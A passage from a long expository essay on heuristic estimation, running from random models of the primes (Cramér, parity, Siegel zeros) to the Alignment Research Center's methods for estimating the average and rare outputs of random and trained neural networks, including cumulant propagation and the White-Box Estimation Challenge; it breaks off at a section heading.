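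Swan's example belongs to a larger family. Bender and Wittenberg (2005), in *A potential analogue of Schinzel's hypothesis for polynomials with coefficients in Fq[t]*, describe counterexamples by Conrad, Conrad and Gross over every finite field. The three also proposed a corrected formula for a single polynomial, which Bender and Wittenberg say agrees well with numerical evidence. If the formula is right, this kind of total failure happens for single polynomials only when every exponent of the variable is a multiple of p, where p is the number that counts as zero in the field (2 for F₂).

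Once people understood what had gone wrong, they could repair the default using the discriminant rather than a longer list of primes. Whole numbers have no derivative, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for telling whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors, so the same failure doesn't carry over to the ordinary primes in any obvious way.

### What nobody can rule out for the primes

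The parity of the number of prime factors is also the main obstacle to proving the twin prime conjecture. The Liouville function λ records this parity, counting repeated factors each time they appear. It is +1 when the number of prime factors is even and −1 when it is odd. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1.

Terence Tao's *Open question the parity problem in sieve theory* (2007) explains the difficulty. A sieve combines counts of numbers with given remainders to estimate how many numbers are left after we cross out multiples of primes. It can show that there are infinitely many pairs differing by two in which each number has at most nine prime factors. But without an additional ingredient, it cannot give a useful lower bound on the size of any set whose members all have an odd number of prime factors, such as the primes, or all have an even number. Its upper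 bounds for these sets are too large by a factor of at least 2.

In a discussion following *Heath-Brown's theorem on prime twins and Siegel zeroes* (2015), Tao describes a scenario in which, whenever x and x+2 both have few prime factors, one has an even number of them and the other an odd number. There would then be essentially no twin primes, since two primes each have one prime factor, an odd number. Tao says this scenario is consistent with everything sieve theory can take as input, even the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, a very strong unproved statement about how evenly the primes and similar sequences spread among remainders. So we could know a great deal about remainders and still be unable to rule out that the twin prime estimate is completely wrong.

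Hardly anyone thinks we live in that world. Mathematicians usually expect λ to behave like a series of coin tosses. Under the Chowla conjecture, which makes part of this expectation precise, λ(x) and λ(x+2) agree on average as often as they disagree. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that Tao had proved a weaker, logarithmic version, and that Helfgott and Radziwiłł later found a stronger and more widely applicable result. The full conjecture remained open, and Tao called proving it a "warmup or steppingstone" to harder problems.

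A different approach to the twin prime count has the same gap. *On the Twin Prime Conjecture* describes a calculation that gives the Hardy–Littlewood estimate plus some remaining terms. Mathematicians expect these terms to cancel but cannot prove it, although they can prove that the corresponding terms cancel in similar, simpler problems.

The primes also have known structure that affects how much their counts fluctuate. In *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, Brent (2014) presents computations suggesting that a suitably adjusted Cramér model fits twin primes better than the plain model fits the primes. He connects the difference to the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros influence how the number of primes up to x departs from its estimate.

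Related functions could have zeros with much larger effects. A real Dirichlet character assigns +1, −1 or 0 to each whole number in a repeating pattern, so that the value of a product is the product of the values. One such character assigns +1 to numbers with remainder 1 on division by 4, −1 to those with remainder 3, and 0 to even numbers. In the long run, primes take the values +1 and −1 equally often. Each character has its own version of the zeta function, and a zero of that function extremely close to 1 is called a Siegel zero. If a character that repeats every q numbers had a Siegel zero, most primes over a long range of sizes around q would take the value −1, so they would fall in only half of the remainders where we expect to find primes.

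Tao calls this the "strongest surviving alternative to the conjectural picture" of the primes. Number theorists have ruled out some more extreme alternatives, though not easily. The probabilistic arguments against Siegel zeros assume that the primes or λ behave randomly, so they can't independently check that assumption.

Siegel zeros would make it easier to prove results about twin primes, because in the range where the character has this effect, it reveals the parity that a sieve cannot detect. Roger Heath-Brown used this to prove that if there are Siegel zeros, there are infinitely many twin primes. Friedlander and Iwaniec (2016) give a version that starts to apply once x exceeds the 3,500th power of the character's period. Tao and Teräväinen (2021), in *The Hardy–Littlewood–Chowla Conjecture in the Presence of a Siegel Zero*, widen the range and show that the Hardy–Littlewood formula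 for pairs would hold for infinitely many values of x. So Siegel zeros, the best-known threat to the standard picture, would ruin estimates for primes with particular remainders but leave the twin prime estimate intact at those values.

All this is good reason to trust the twin prime estimate, but it doesn't show that the list of corrections is complete. The only known corrections that change the limit come from small primes, and Christiano and colleagues say that finding one from another source would be a major surprise.

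### Which corrections count

Mathematicians must also decide which facts they may add to a random model. *Heuristics in Arithmetic and randomness* (2023), a set of lecture slides, describes the usual procedure, which it calls "more hubristic than heuristic". Mathematicians list everything they know about the structure of a problem, treat the rest as random, and compute.

A natural way to make the procedure precise is to prove a property of our choice about the primes, then replace the primes with a random set that has that property. This handles the correction for even numbers, but Christiano and colleagues point out in a footnote that it also lets us reach any conclusion we like.

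Suppose someone wants to argue that there are no twin primes between 1,000 and 2,000, which is false because 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime. They can use the property "either the set has no twin pairs between 1,000 and 2,000, or it matches the primes exactly up to 1,000." The primes have this property because they trivially satisfy the second half. But a random set from the Cramér model is far more likely to satisfy the first half than the second. If we keep only the random sets with the property, almost all of them have no twin pairs in the range, so the argument reaches a false conclusion even though every step uses a proved fact.

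Any mathematician would reject this property as contrived and accept "contains no even number above 2" as natural, but that judgment is hard to turn into a rule. Requiring properties to be short would not exclude the contrived one, which can be stated in a single sentence. Allowing only facts about remainders would exclude it, but would also exclude the identity for cubes and the discriminant argument for Swan's polynomial.

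Deciding when to use a model takes the same kind of judgment. Christiano and colleagues cite Pintz for the view that the Cramér model suits "global" questions, and note that nobody has defined "global." They want to derive such models from simpler principles so that an estimator does not need a long list of special rules.

### How often the method works

Christiano and colleagues' survey of Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory also relies on this informal judgment. Besides the conjectures that follow from the Cramér model, about 6% follow from the kind of counting used above for Fermat's equation, and many of the others need arguments specific to the problem. Christiano and colleagues say most of the exceptions involve advanced concepts or arguments they lacked the expertise to assess, and they guess that a specialist could find convincing arguments for more than 90% of the conjectures.

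They acknowledge that without a formal definition of a heuristic argument, they can't measure how often someone could produce an equally convincing argument for a false statement. This gap is serious because a method that supports 90% of true conjectures is not much use if it would also support most of their negations.

The sample is also a problem. Mathematicians often propose a conjecture because a heuristic argument supports it, so we should expect famous conjectures to have such arguments. A list of unsolved problems also leaves out cases where someone has already found the hidden structure and settled the question, such as Fermat's equation for cubes and Swan's polynomial. It would be fairer to choose equations by a mechanical rule, write down the default and the standard corrections for each, and only then find out which ones have solutions.

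## Default estimates for networks with random weights

Estimates about primes start from a single density, given by the prime number theorem. Circuits and networks have no such theorem, so their default estimates have to come from their wiring. We start at the inputs, work forward one step at a time, and treat the quantities combined at each step as independent.

The three-input circuit of Christiano and colleagues shows what this leaves out. One wiring that gives their numbers has inputs x, y and z, each on half of the time. Gate A is on when x and at least one of y and z are on. Gate B is on when y and at least one of x and z are on. Each gate is on for three of the eight possible inputs, so the default estimate of 3/8 is exact for both.

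The final gate is on when exactly one of A and B is on, which has probability P(A) + P(B) − 2P(A and B). If A and B were independent, P(A and B) would be 9/64, which gives the default estimate of 30/64. But A and B are both on whenever x and y are, so P(A and B) is actually 1/4, and the final gate is on with probability 1/4. The error comes entirely from ignoring the covariance between A and B, which is 1/4 − 9/64 = 7/64. An estimator that tracked this covariance as well as the two probabilities would have been exact.

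A large computation has too many such numbers to track. A layer of 1,000 units has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, and larger groups of units might depend on one another in ways that their pairs and triples do not reveal. An estimator has to leave out most of these dependencies, which is justified only if there is some reason to think the omitted ones are small.

### Carrying means through a network

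There is such a reason for one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plain layered network described earlier. The network has n inputs, L hidden layers of n units each, and n outputs. The weights leading into each hidden layer form an n × n table, W, and a final table of weights produces the outputs. In most of the experiments, the units' non-linear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

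The inputs are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and the goal is to find the average of each output over all inputs. The weights are also independent Gaussian draws, with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps the numbers at about the same size from layer to layer.

The cheapest estimator in the paper is mean propagation. It carries an estimated mean μⱼ for each unit j and a single number s² for the average variance in the layer. Multiplying by the weights gives unit i of the next layer

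- mean: mᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ μⱼ
- variance: σᵢ² = s² Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²

The first formula is exact if the incoming means are exact. The second uses the presumption of independence again, because it assumes that the incoming units are uncorrelated, meaning that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] for any two different units X and Y.

For the ReLU step, the estimator treats each unit's value as Gaussian with this mean and variance. The mean after ReLU is then mᵢΦ(mᵢ/σᵢ) + σᵢg(mᵢ/σᵢ), where g(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. A similar formula gives each unit's variance, and the average of these variances is the next s². Wu and colleagues trace such formulas back at least to a 1999 paper by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton.

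Before ReLU, every unit in the first layer has mean 0 and variance close to 2. After ReLU, its mean is about 0.56 and its variance about 0.68. The mean of a second-layer unit before ReLU is therefore about 0.56 times the sum of its weights. These sums vary enough that a unit is positive about three quarters of the time if its sum is one standard deviation above average, and about a quarter of the time if its sum is one standard deviation below. From this layer on, the estimate depends on the network's particular weights.

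### Adding covariances and higher cumulants

Mean propagation would miss the 7/64 in the circuit. Covariance propagation replaces the single number s² with a table C of covariances, one for each pair of units. Multiplying by the weights W turns C into WCWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped. This step adds no error. The ReLU step multiplies the covariance of units i and j by cᵢcⱼ, where cᵢ is the probability that unit i is positive. The intuition is that a small change in a unit's value gets through ReLU only when the unit is positive.

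Multiplying by cᵢcⱼ is an approximation. If the values before ReLU are jointly Gaussian, the exact covariance afterwards is an infinite series in powers of Cᵢⱼ, and cᵢcⱼCᵢⱼ is only its first term. We can ignore the other terms if Cᵢⱼ is small enough.

In the first layer, the covariance of units i and j is the sum of WᵢₖWⱼₖ over all n inputs k. These products are as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel and leave a total of about 2/√n in size, compared with a variance of 2. The correlation between two units is therefore about 1/√n, or 6% at width 256. For two units with mean 0 and correlation ρ, the second term of the series is ρ/π times the first, so here it is about 2% as large, and it would be smaller in a wider network.

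A unit's correlation with itself is always 1. Using only the first term for a unit's own variance therefore gives 0.25σ² instead of the correct 0.34σ², an error of about a quarter that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. To avoid this, the estimator computes each unit's variance separately, with the exact formula for a Gaussian. When Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment and a related one for odd orders, the error stopped falling as the width grew, and the method no longer performed as well as sampling.

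After the first layer, the values before ReLU are not quite Gaussian, so even exact covariances don't fully describe them. Cumulants of order three and above measure the difference, since they are all zero for a Gaussian. The third cumulant of three quantities, for example, is the average product of their deviations from their means. Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to some order K through the network. It is mean propagation when K = 1 and covariance propagation when K = 2.

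The third-order table has an entry κᵢⱼₖ for each triple of units. The multiplication step applies the weights three times, once for each index. To leading order, the ReLU step replaces κᵢⱼₖ with

cᵢcⱼcₖκᵢⱼₖ + dᵢcⱼcₖCᵢⱼCᵢₖ + (two similar terms with j and k in the role of i),

where dᵢ is the height at zero of unit i's bell curve. The terms with d explain how three-way dependencies arise in a network whose inputs had none. If unit i has some correlation with j and some with k, the bend in ReLU at zero combines the two links into one that involves all three. Since each C is about 1/√n, their product is about 1/n.

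Each further unit in a cumulant makes it smaller by a factor of about √n, except when every unit appears an even number of times. For example, the fourth cumulant of i, i, j and j is about 1/n, as large as a third cumulant. So when K is odd, the estimator also tracks a single number that adds up the entries of this kind at order K + 1. For K = 1, that number is s².

This is why high-order terms are safe to drop. If we stop at covariances, the first term we drop is about 1/n, so the estimated means should be off by about 1/n and the squared error by about 1/n². In general, stopping at order K leaves a squared error of about 1/nᴷ.

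### Comparison with sampling in theory

Sampling with N random inputs has a squared error of about 1/N, and each run of the network takes about n² multiplications per layer. Reaching a squared error of ε² therefore takes time proportional to n²/ε².

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers, as the width n grows. First, cumulant propagation reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², so it at least matches sampling. Second, when ε² is no larger than about 1/n², a faster version takes time of order n/ε², an improvement by a factor of n. The speedup comes from storing the largest table compactly. For K = 3, for example, the faster version stores about n² numbers instead of n³ and gives the same final estimate.

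For a network of width n, covariance propagation takes time of order n³, about the same as running n samples. Its squared error is of order 1/n², which sampling would need about n² runs to reach. At width 256, ignoring constant factors, covariance propagation matches the accuracy of 65,536 runs in the time it takes to do 256.

The proofs require polynomial activation functions, so they do not cover ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend them to it. The error in both theorems is an average over random draws of the weights, so neither theorem guarantees a small error for a given network.

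### Comparison with sampling in practice

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs to get the true averages. They measured computation in arithmetic operations.

At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. The versions that save compute had errors around 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling for the same compute, and sometimes more than 100 times smaller. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by only a factor of 1 to 10. The squared error also fell with width as 1/nᴷ once the networks were wide enough, as the theory predicts. Replacing ReLU with two other common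 activation functions gave similar results.

The gains are smaller when measured in running time instead of operations. The code spends most of its running time on a small share of the operations, which it carries out inefficiently, and with more than two hidden layers much of the advantage can disappear. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this. Narrow networks have a more basic limit, since tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse when the neglected terms are not small.

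Wu and colleagues also tested rare events, which matter more for ARC's purposes. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They compared third-order cumulant propagation with sampling that used about the same amount of compute (5,695 samples).

If an event's probability is below 1 in 5,695, a sample of 5,695 will probably contain no instance of it, and if one does appear, the estimate will be much too high. Below this probability, sampling has a larger error than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation kept its relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower (around 1 in 570,000). It was more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower (around 1 in 57 million), beyond which no method did much better than guessing zero.

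One alternative fitted a Gaussian to samples of the threshold's input and read off the chance of exceeding 3. This did worse, mainly because it ignored the third cumulant, which describes how lopsided the distribution is. Another alternative also estimated the third cumulant from samples. It came closer, but cumulant propagation calculated the third cumulant more accurately than sampling could.

So the calculation can give a usable probability for an event too rare to expect in any sample of practical size. That probability is still far larger than the 2⁻²⁵⁶ in the example Christiano and colleagues used to argue against sampling. The event, an output above 3, was also defined in advance and lies in the tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution.

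### How this differs from the Cramér model

The Cramér model estimates properties of the primes by replacing them with a random set. The literal counterpart for a network would be to replace it with another network drawn from the same distribution. The estimate for every output would then be 0, because the weights in the last layer are as likely to be negative as positive. Much of the theory of wide networks averages over weights in this way, with the input held fixed.

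Wu and colleagues' estimator uses every weight of the actual network, and only the inputs vary. The randomness of the weights matters only afterwards, in the argument that the dropped cumulants are small.

Theorems about networks with random weights hold on average over a large family of networks. Number theorists have only one sequence of primes, so they cannot prove that their estimates hold for most sequences. They check the estimates against counts of primes instead.

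Such an average allows exceptions. Suppose every unit in the first layer had a twin with the same incoming and outgoing weights. The correlation between twins would be 1, so the first term of the series would approximate their covariance as poorly as it approximates a unit's own variance. Covariance propagation would then put the variances in the second layer about 13% too low, and making the network wider would not help. Random draws essentially never produce such twins, and anyone who noticed them could easily repair the estimate. Like the remark about even numbers, the repair would correct the default for a specific dependency that there was no reason to expect.

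For typical random networks, we know in advance which corrections to make and in what order, as we do with small primes. Each order matters less than the one before by a power of the width. The Alignment Research Center therefore treats the explanation π as empty in this setting. Something like the strong reading of the comparison holds here, with two qualifications. The correction for a small prime is a single factor, while the correction for covariances at width 256 is a table of about 33,000 different numbers for each layer. Also, the corrections shrink quickly only if the network is wide compared with its depth.

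### Depth and the White-Box Estimation Challenge

Each layer adds a little error to the estimates and passes on the errors from earlier layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error divided by the variance of an output is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Their measurements at width 256 roughly agree. Sampling error, measured the same way, does not depend on depth. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, even the versions that use less computation did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

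In late May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on these results. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each unit in the last layer. AIcrowd scores each program by its squared error, and reduces that score by up to half if the program uses less compute than permitted. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

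The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of width 256 and allowed enough computation for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, which the participant jamesrahenry compiled in August 2026 with help from a language model, collects the explanations that entrants published. One entrant found that estimates built from means and covariances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Another found that an error in the estimated means neither shrinks nor grows from one layer to the next, so the small errors from all 32 layers add up. The gain from the organisers' third-order code dropped from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, where the code was also unstable.

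A third entrant found that multiplying the covariance-based estimates by 0.9921 cut their squared error by about two thirds. At this depth, that did as well as tracking all the third cumulants, with 1/500 of the computation. Nobody has derived 0.9921; it was fitted to data, whereas Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan's formula for last digits had no fitted constants. The factor improves the estimates without explaining their error, so it is a poor example of the kind of correction ARC wants. But since the same number works across many random networks, the results suggest that the error has a simple explanation.

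The census covers only entrants who published their methods, so it omits the leaders on the public scoreboard, who had published nothing. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes one of the entries that used no sampling. The entry carries means, covariances and part of the third-order table through all 32 layers, using trained corrections along the way.

For the second phase, AIcrowd changed the networks to width 1,024 with 16 layers, explicitly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduces L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the four-layer experiments where cumulant propagation did well. If the conjecture about depth is right, the relative squared errors should be similar too. However, the more efficient third-order version needs more computation relative to sampling. The ratio of its computation to that of a single run grows with both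 width and depth, and is about 16 times as high here as in the four-layer networks.

The change seems to have helped. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a third-order cumulant method that ranked around tenth on the public scoreboard while using a quarter of the compute budget. That ranking is provisional, because submissions close on 17 October 2026 and the final ranking depends on a re-run with new networks. In the first phase, the results went against ARC's expectation. At depth 32, the known corrections were not enough to beat well-designed sampling, though this does not settle what the best possible algorithm is.

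### Networks that reuse their weights

Estimating the average output of a deep network is even harder when every layer has the same weights. A recurrent neural network applies the same weights at every step and feeds each result into the next step. The Alignment Research Center would like to estimate the average output of random recurrent networks and expects this to be much harder than for MLPs.

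The argument that covariances are about 1/√n assumes that each layer's weights are independent of the values they multiply. This holds in a random MLP because each layer's weights are drawn independently, so the products have no tendency to line up and mostly cancel. A recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step, so from the second step on, the values already depend on the weights that multiply them. An accidental pattern in those weights acts at every step, rather than once as in an MLP, and its effects can build up.

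The Alignment Research Center (ARC) connects this to the fact that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can, given suitable weights and enough steps. ARC thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in a random recurrent network than in a random MLP. If a network happened to contain something like a working program, its average output could depend on what that program does, and a table of low-order cumulants would not reveal this. ARC suggests that an estimator for random recurrent networks might be major progress towards the general method it wants, even though these networks are untrained.

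## What training does to the default estimate

High-order terms are safe to drop in a wide random network because its weights are independent of the values they multiply. Gradient descent removes this independence because it adjusts each weight to lower the loss, and the adjustment depends on the values reaching that weight.

### A small bias in many weights

Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 terms that are each +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. Now suppose training gives each sign a 51% chance of matching a particular pattern of pluses and minuses across the neuron's inputs. When that pattern appears, about 5,100 terms are positive and 4,900 are negative, so the mean rises to 200 × 0.01 = 2. About 98% of neurons trained this way would have a positive sum when the pattern appears, compared with half before training.

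No single weight looks unusual, since each still has size 0.01 and the signs are almost balanced. Even a whole neuron doesn't stand out, because a random one would agree with a given pattern at least this often about 2% of the time. The bias is obvious only across many neurons. With 1,000 neurons, 5.1 million of the 10 million signs would agree with the signal, which is 63 standard deviations above the 5 million expected by chance.

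Cumulant propagation uses the actual weights, so it will calculate this neuron's shift of 2 correctly if the pattern shows up in the means it tracks. It can still go wrong because of the terms it drops, since training can bias their signs too. A sum of N terms of equal size shifts by two standard deviations when the share of agreeing signs exceeds one half by 1/√N. That excess is one percentage point for 10,000 terms and about 0.06 percentage points for 2.8 million, which is roughly the number of triples in a layer of 256 units.

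The example shows that structure spread over every weight can be described without listing every weight. The shift depends on one number, the overlap between weights and signal, which is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. An estimator given the overlap can add 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2 and treat everything else as random. It also needs the signal, which may take 10,000 signs to write down, but many neurons can share one signal. For 1,000 neurons that share a signal, 10,000 signs and 1,000 overlaps describe the bias in 10 million weights.

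We can sometimes find such a bias without knowing the signal by looking at the singular values of the table of weights, which measure how much the table stretches inputs in different directions. For a 10,000 × 10,000 table of random entries of size 0.01, the largest singular value is close to 2. If every neuron's weights agree with one shared signal 51% of the time, random matrix theory predicts one singular value near 2.5, clearly separate from the rest. At 50.5%, that value merges with the others, although the bias still shifts each neuron's sum by one standard deviation.

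Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared real networks with random tables in this way. They found that smaller, older networks looked like a random table plus a few large singular values, while large modern networks had a long tail of large values with no clear edge. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2025), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found that pretrained language models also depart from randomness among their smallest singular values. Setting the unusual values to zero harmed the models' predictions far more than removing values from the middle of the range. The middle looks random, but the 50.5% case shows that looking random doesn't rule out structure.

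### A trained second layer

The simplest trained network that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied in depth has a random first layer and a trained second layer. It has n₀ Gaussian inputs, a very wide hidden layer of n₁ units, and one output, which passes through a final non-linear function. In the problem ARC posed in 2025, an estimator must estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation, whatever the second-layer weights v are.

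Training the second layer leaves the hidden units with the same joint distribution as in a random network, including the same tiny high-order cumulants. But the output layer takes a weighted sum f of the units, with weights v, so the fourth cumulant of f, for example, is the sum of vᵢvⱼvₖvₗκᵢⱼₖₗ over all choices of four units. Training can make the products of weights agree with the κ's, just as it made the neuron's signs agree with the signal. The largest cumulants of f may then be of high order, so ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work.

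For example, suppose a network is trained to compute f(x) = x₁x₂x₃x₄, which a wide enough hidden layer of ReLUs can approximate. This f has mean 0, variance 1 and third cumulant 0, so an estimator that uses only the first three cumulants gives the same result for f as for a standard Gaussian. But the fourth cumulant of f is 78, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. If the network then applies a ReLU to f, the Gaussian estimate of the average output is 0.40, about twice the true value of 0.20.

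ARC describes f directly as a polynomial in the inputs, written in the Hermite basis, whose terms are uncorrelated when the inputs are Gaussian. It collects the coefficients of each degree d in a d-dimensional table. The cumulants of f are then infinite sums in which each term joins several copies of these tables. Computing the cumulants requires obtaining the tables and adding up the sums.

For the first task, the estimator receives the tables as its explanation π. ARC limits π to roughly the length of the list of trained weights, and finds that the necessary tables fit if the estimator only has to match sampling with fewer than n₁ samples. It also believes that an algorithm could learn the tables during gradient descent. How much information the tables contain depends heavily on what the network has learned. For x₁x₂x₃x₄ they contain only one distinct nonzero coefficient, but for a general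 function of 100 inputs the degree-four table alone has about 4.4 million distinct entries.

ARC has only partly solved the second task. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sums by brute force. If the layer is large but not enormous, the estimator needs a quick way to recognise and skip negligible terms. ARC also warns that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity. Even a full solution would not cover networks in which training has changed both layers.

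An explanation π can also be simpler. If an estimator cannot track every covariance, π could list the ones worth tracking or a few important third-order dependencies. But nobody has a general method for finding this information. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Research Center's research, one of its researchers writes that the center does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of turning learned structure into advice. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag."

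### Training a network on its own estimate

Wu and colleagues also tried cumulant propagation on networks during training. They trained a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. Gradient descent lowered an estimate of the student's average error calculated from the weights of both networks, whereas ordinary training measures the error on random inputs.

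The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training that used similar compute per step. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because their estimator has good guarantees only for random networks. But the experiment can't confirm that, because the estimator also does poorly on random networks this narrow.

Wu and colleagues doubt that the method would work throughout training, and propose treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part, which training has selected to lower the loss, and a random part. They take the idea from a 2007 essay by Terence Tao on structure and randomness in the primes. It also resembles Granville's correction of the Cramér model. Granville knew which structure to remove, but Wu and colleagues expect that finding it in a network will require access to the training process.

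### Rare outputs of small transformers

The most direct test of the presumption of independence on trained networks is in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). It used transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often a particular token would get the highest score.

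The researchers used trained transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They tested them on eight kinds of random input, including strings of English words and hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. For nearly every combination of model and input type, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion model runs and allowed each method about 65,536, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most targets even once.

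The method based on the presumption of independence works on the model's last internal layer, where each input produces a list of 512 numbers:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the lists.
2. Rescale the lists so that their components are uncorrelated.
3. Split each list into two parts, one along a direction chosen for its importance to the target token and one containing everything else.
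4. Treat the parts as independent, and combine the first part from each input with the second part from every input.
5. Report the share of the n² combinations for which the target gets the highest score.

With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial samples. If the two parts were independent and contributed equally to the output, the method could detect a one-in-a-billion event from about 30,000 runs.

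Wu and Hilton compared it with two methods that search for inputs likely to produce the target and then correct the estimate for the search. One search adjusts the probabilities of tokens at each position separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs. A simpler baseline fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The table shows the average loss, which is 0 for an exact estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low.

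| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Independent parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Ordinary sampling could do little better here than guessing a constant. The independence method did better than that but worse than both kinds of search, and its advantage over the constant fell from 32% with one layer to 18% with four. Every method's scores are also somewhat inflated, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted separately for each method and input type.

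The independence method improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse loss than the search methods. Wu and Hilton conclude that "a poor independence assumption" limits it. Step 2 has already removed every covariance, so the remaining error must come from higher-order dependencies, which are small in a wide random network.

The size of the error depended on the type of input. In the four-layer model, the method reduced the loss from 2.70 to 1.57 on random English words, but only from 2.48 to 2.43 on hexadecimal strings. On prompts such as "A for American R for Return", which end with a letter whose matching word the model must supply, it reduced the loss only from 2.50 to 2.39, while the random-walk search reached 0.55. The right answer to such a prompt depends on a combination of tokens, and a model that has learned to look it up probably has strong dependencies between its internal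 values.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces the problem more specifically to the heavy tails of language models' internal values, which include a few extreme outliers that can survive the rescaling in step 2. The method then mainly overestimates rare events, because combining an outlier from one input with the rest of another input's values can produce a combination that no real input would. The search methods also have problems, since they often find no suitable input for the rarest targets and return an estimate of zero.

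Wu and Hilton did not run the same test on untrained transformers, so none of this isolates the effect of training. Some of the dependence could come from the architecture or the inputs. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the project, the team then moved on to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. ARC's strong results on random networks came after its weaker ones on trained transformers, and nobody has yet extended the strong results to trained transformers.

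### Recurrent networks that find the second-largest number

Very small trained networks can also be hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has worked longest on recurrent networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

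The smallest of the three networks the paper describes has 10 weights and reads lists of two numbers, so its task is to find the smaller one. It gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. Because it uses ReLUs and no constant terms, the plane of possible inputs (x₀, x₁) divides into six wedges. In each wedge, the network's answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive.

In four wedges, the difference between a₀ and a₁ favours the right answer, whichever is larger. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network makes mistakes only in the slivers between the line x₀ = x₁ and the line where its answer changes. These slivers cover about one part in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 of the plane, which matches the measured error rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

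The second network has 32 weights, reads lists of three, and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, going through every region separately would take too much work to count as a good explanation. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so this approach fails for longer lists.

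The third network has 432 weights, 16 neurons and an accuracy of 95.3% on lists of ten. Before any analysis, a default estimate of its accuracy would be 10%, since it chooses among ten positions. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One stores the largest number so far, apart from the latest, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with various maxima, two of which leave out one earlier number.

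Leaving out one number is useful because it changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest becomes the maximum. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade version. The approximations also get worse for more complicated neurons. So ARC understands much of how the trained network works but still cannot derive the 95.3%.

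Sampling is hard to beat here because about 450 random lists are enough to measure the accuracy to within roughly one percentage point. In January 2026, ARC said that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. Only a few people had tried to find a short explanation, so one may still exist. At least one more person has since taken up the problem, in a LessWrong comment titled *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*.

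### Proofs and the errors left over

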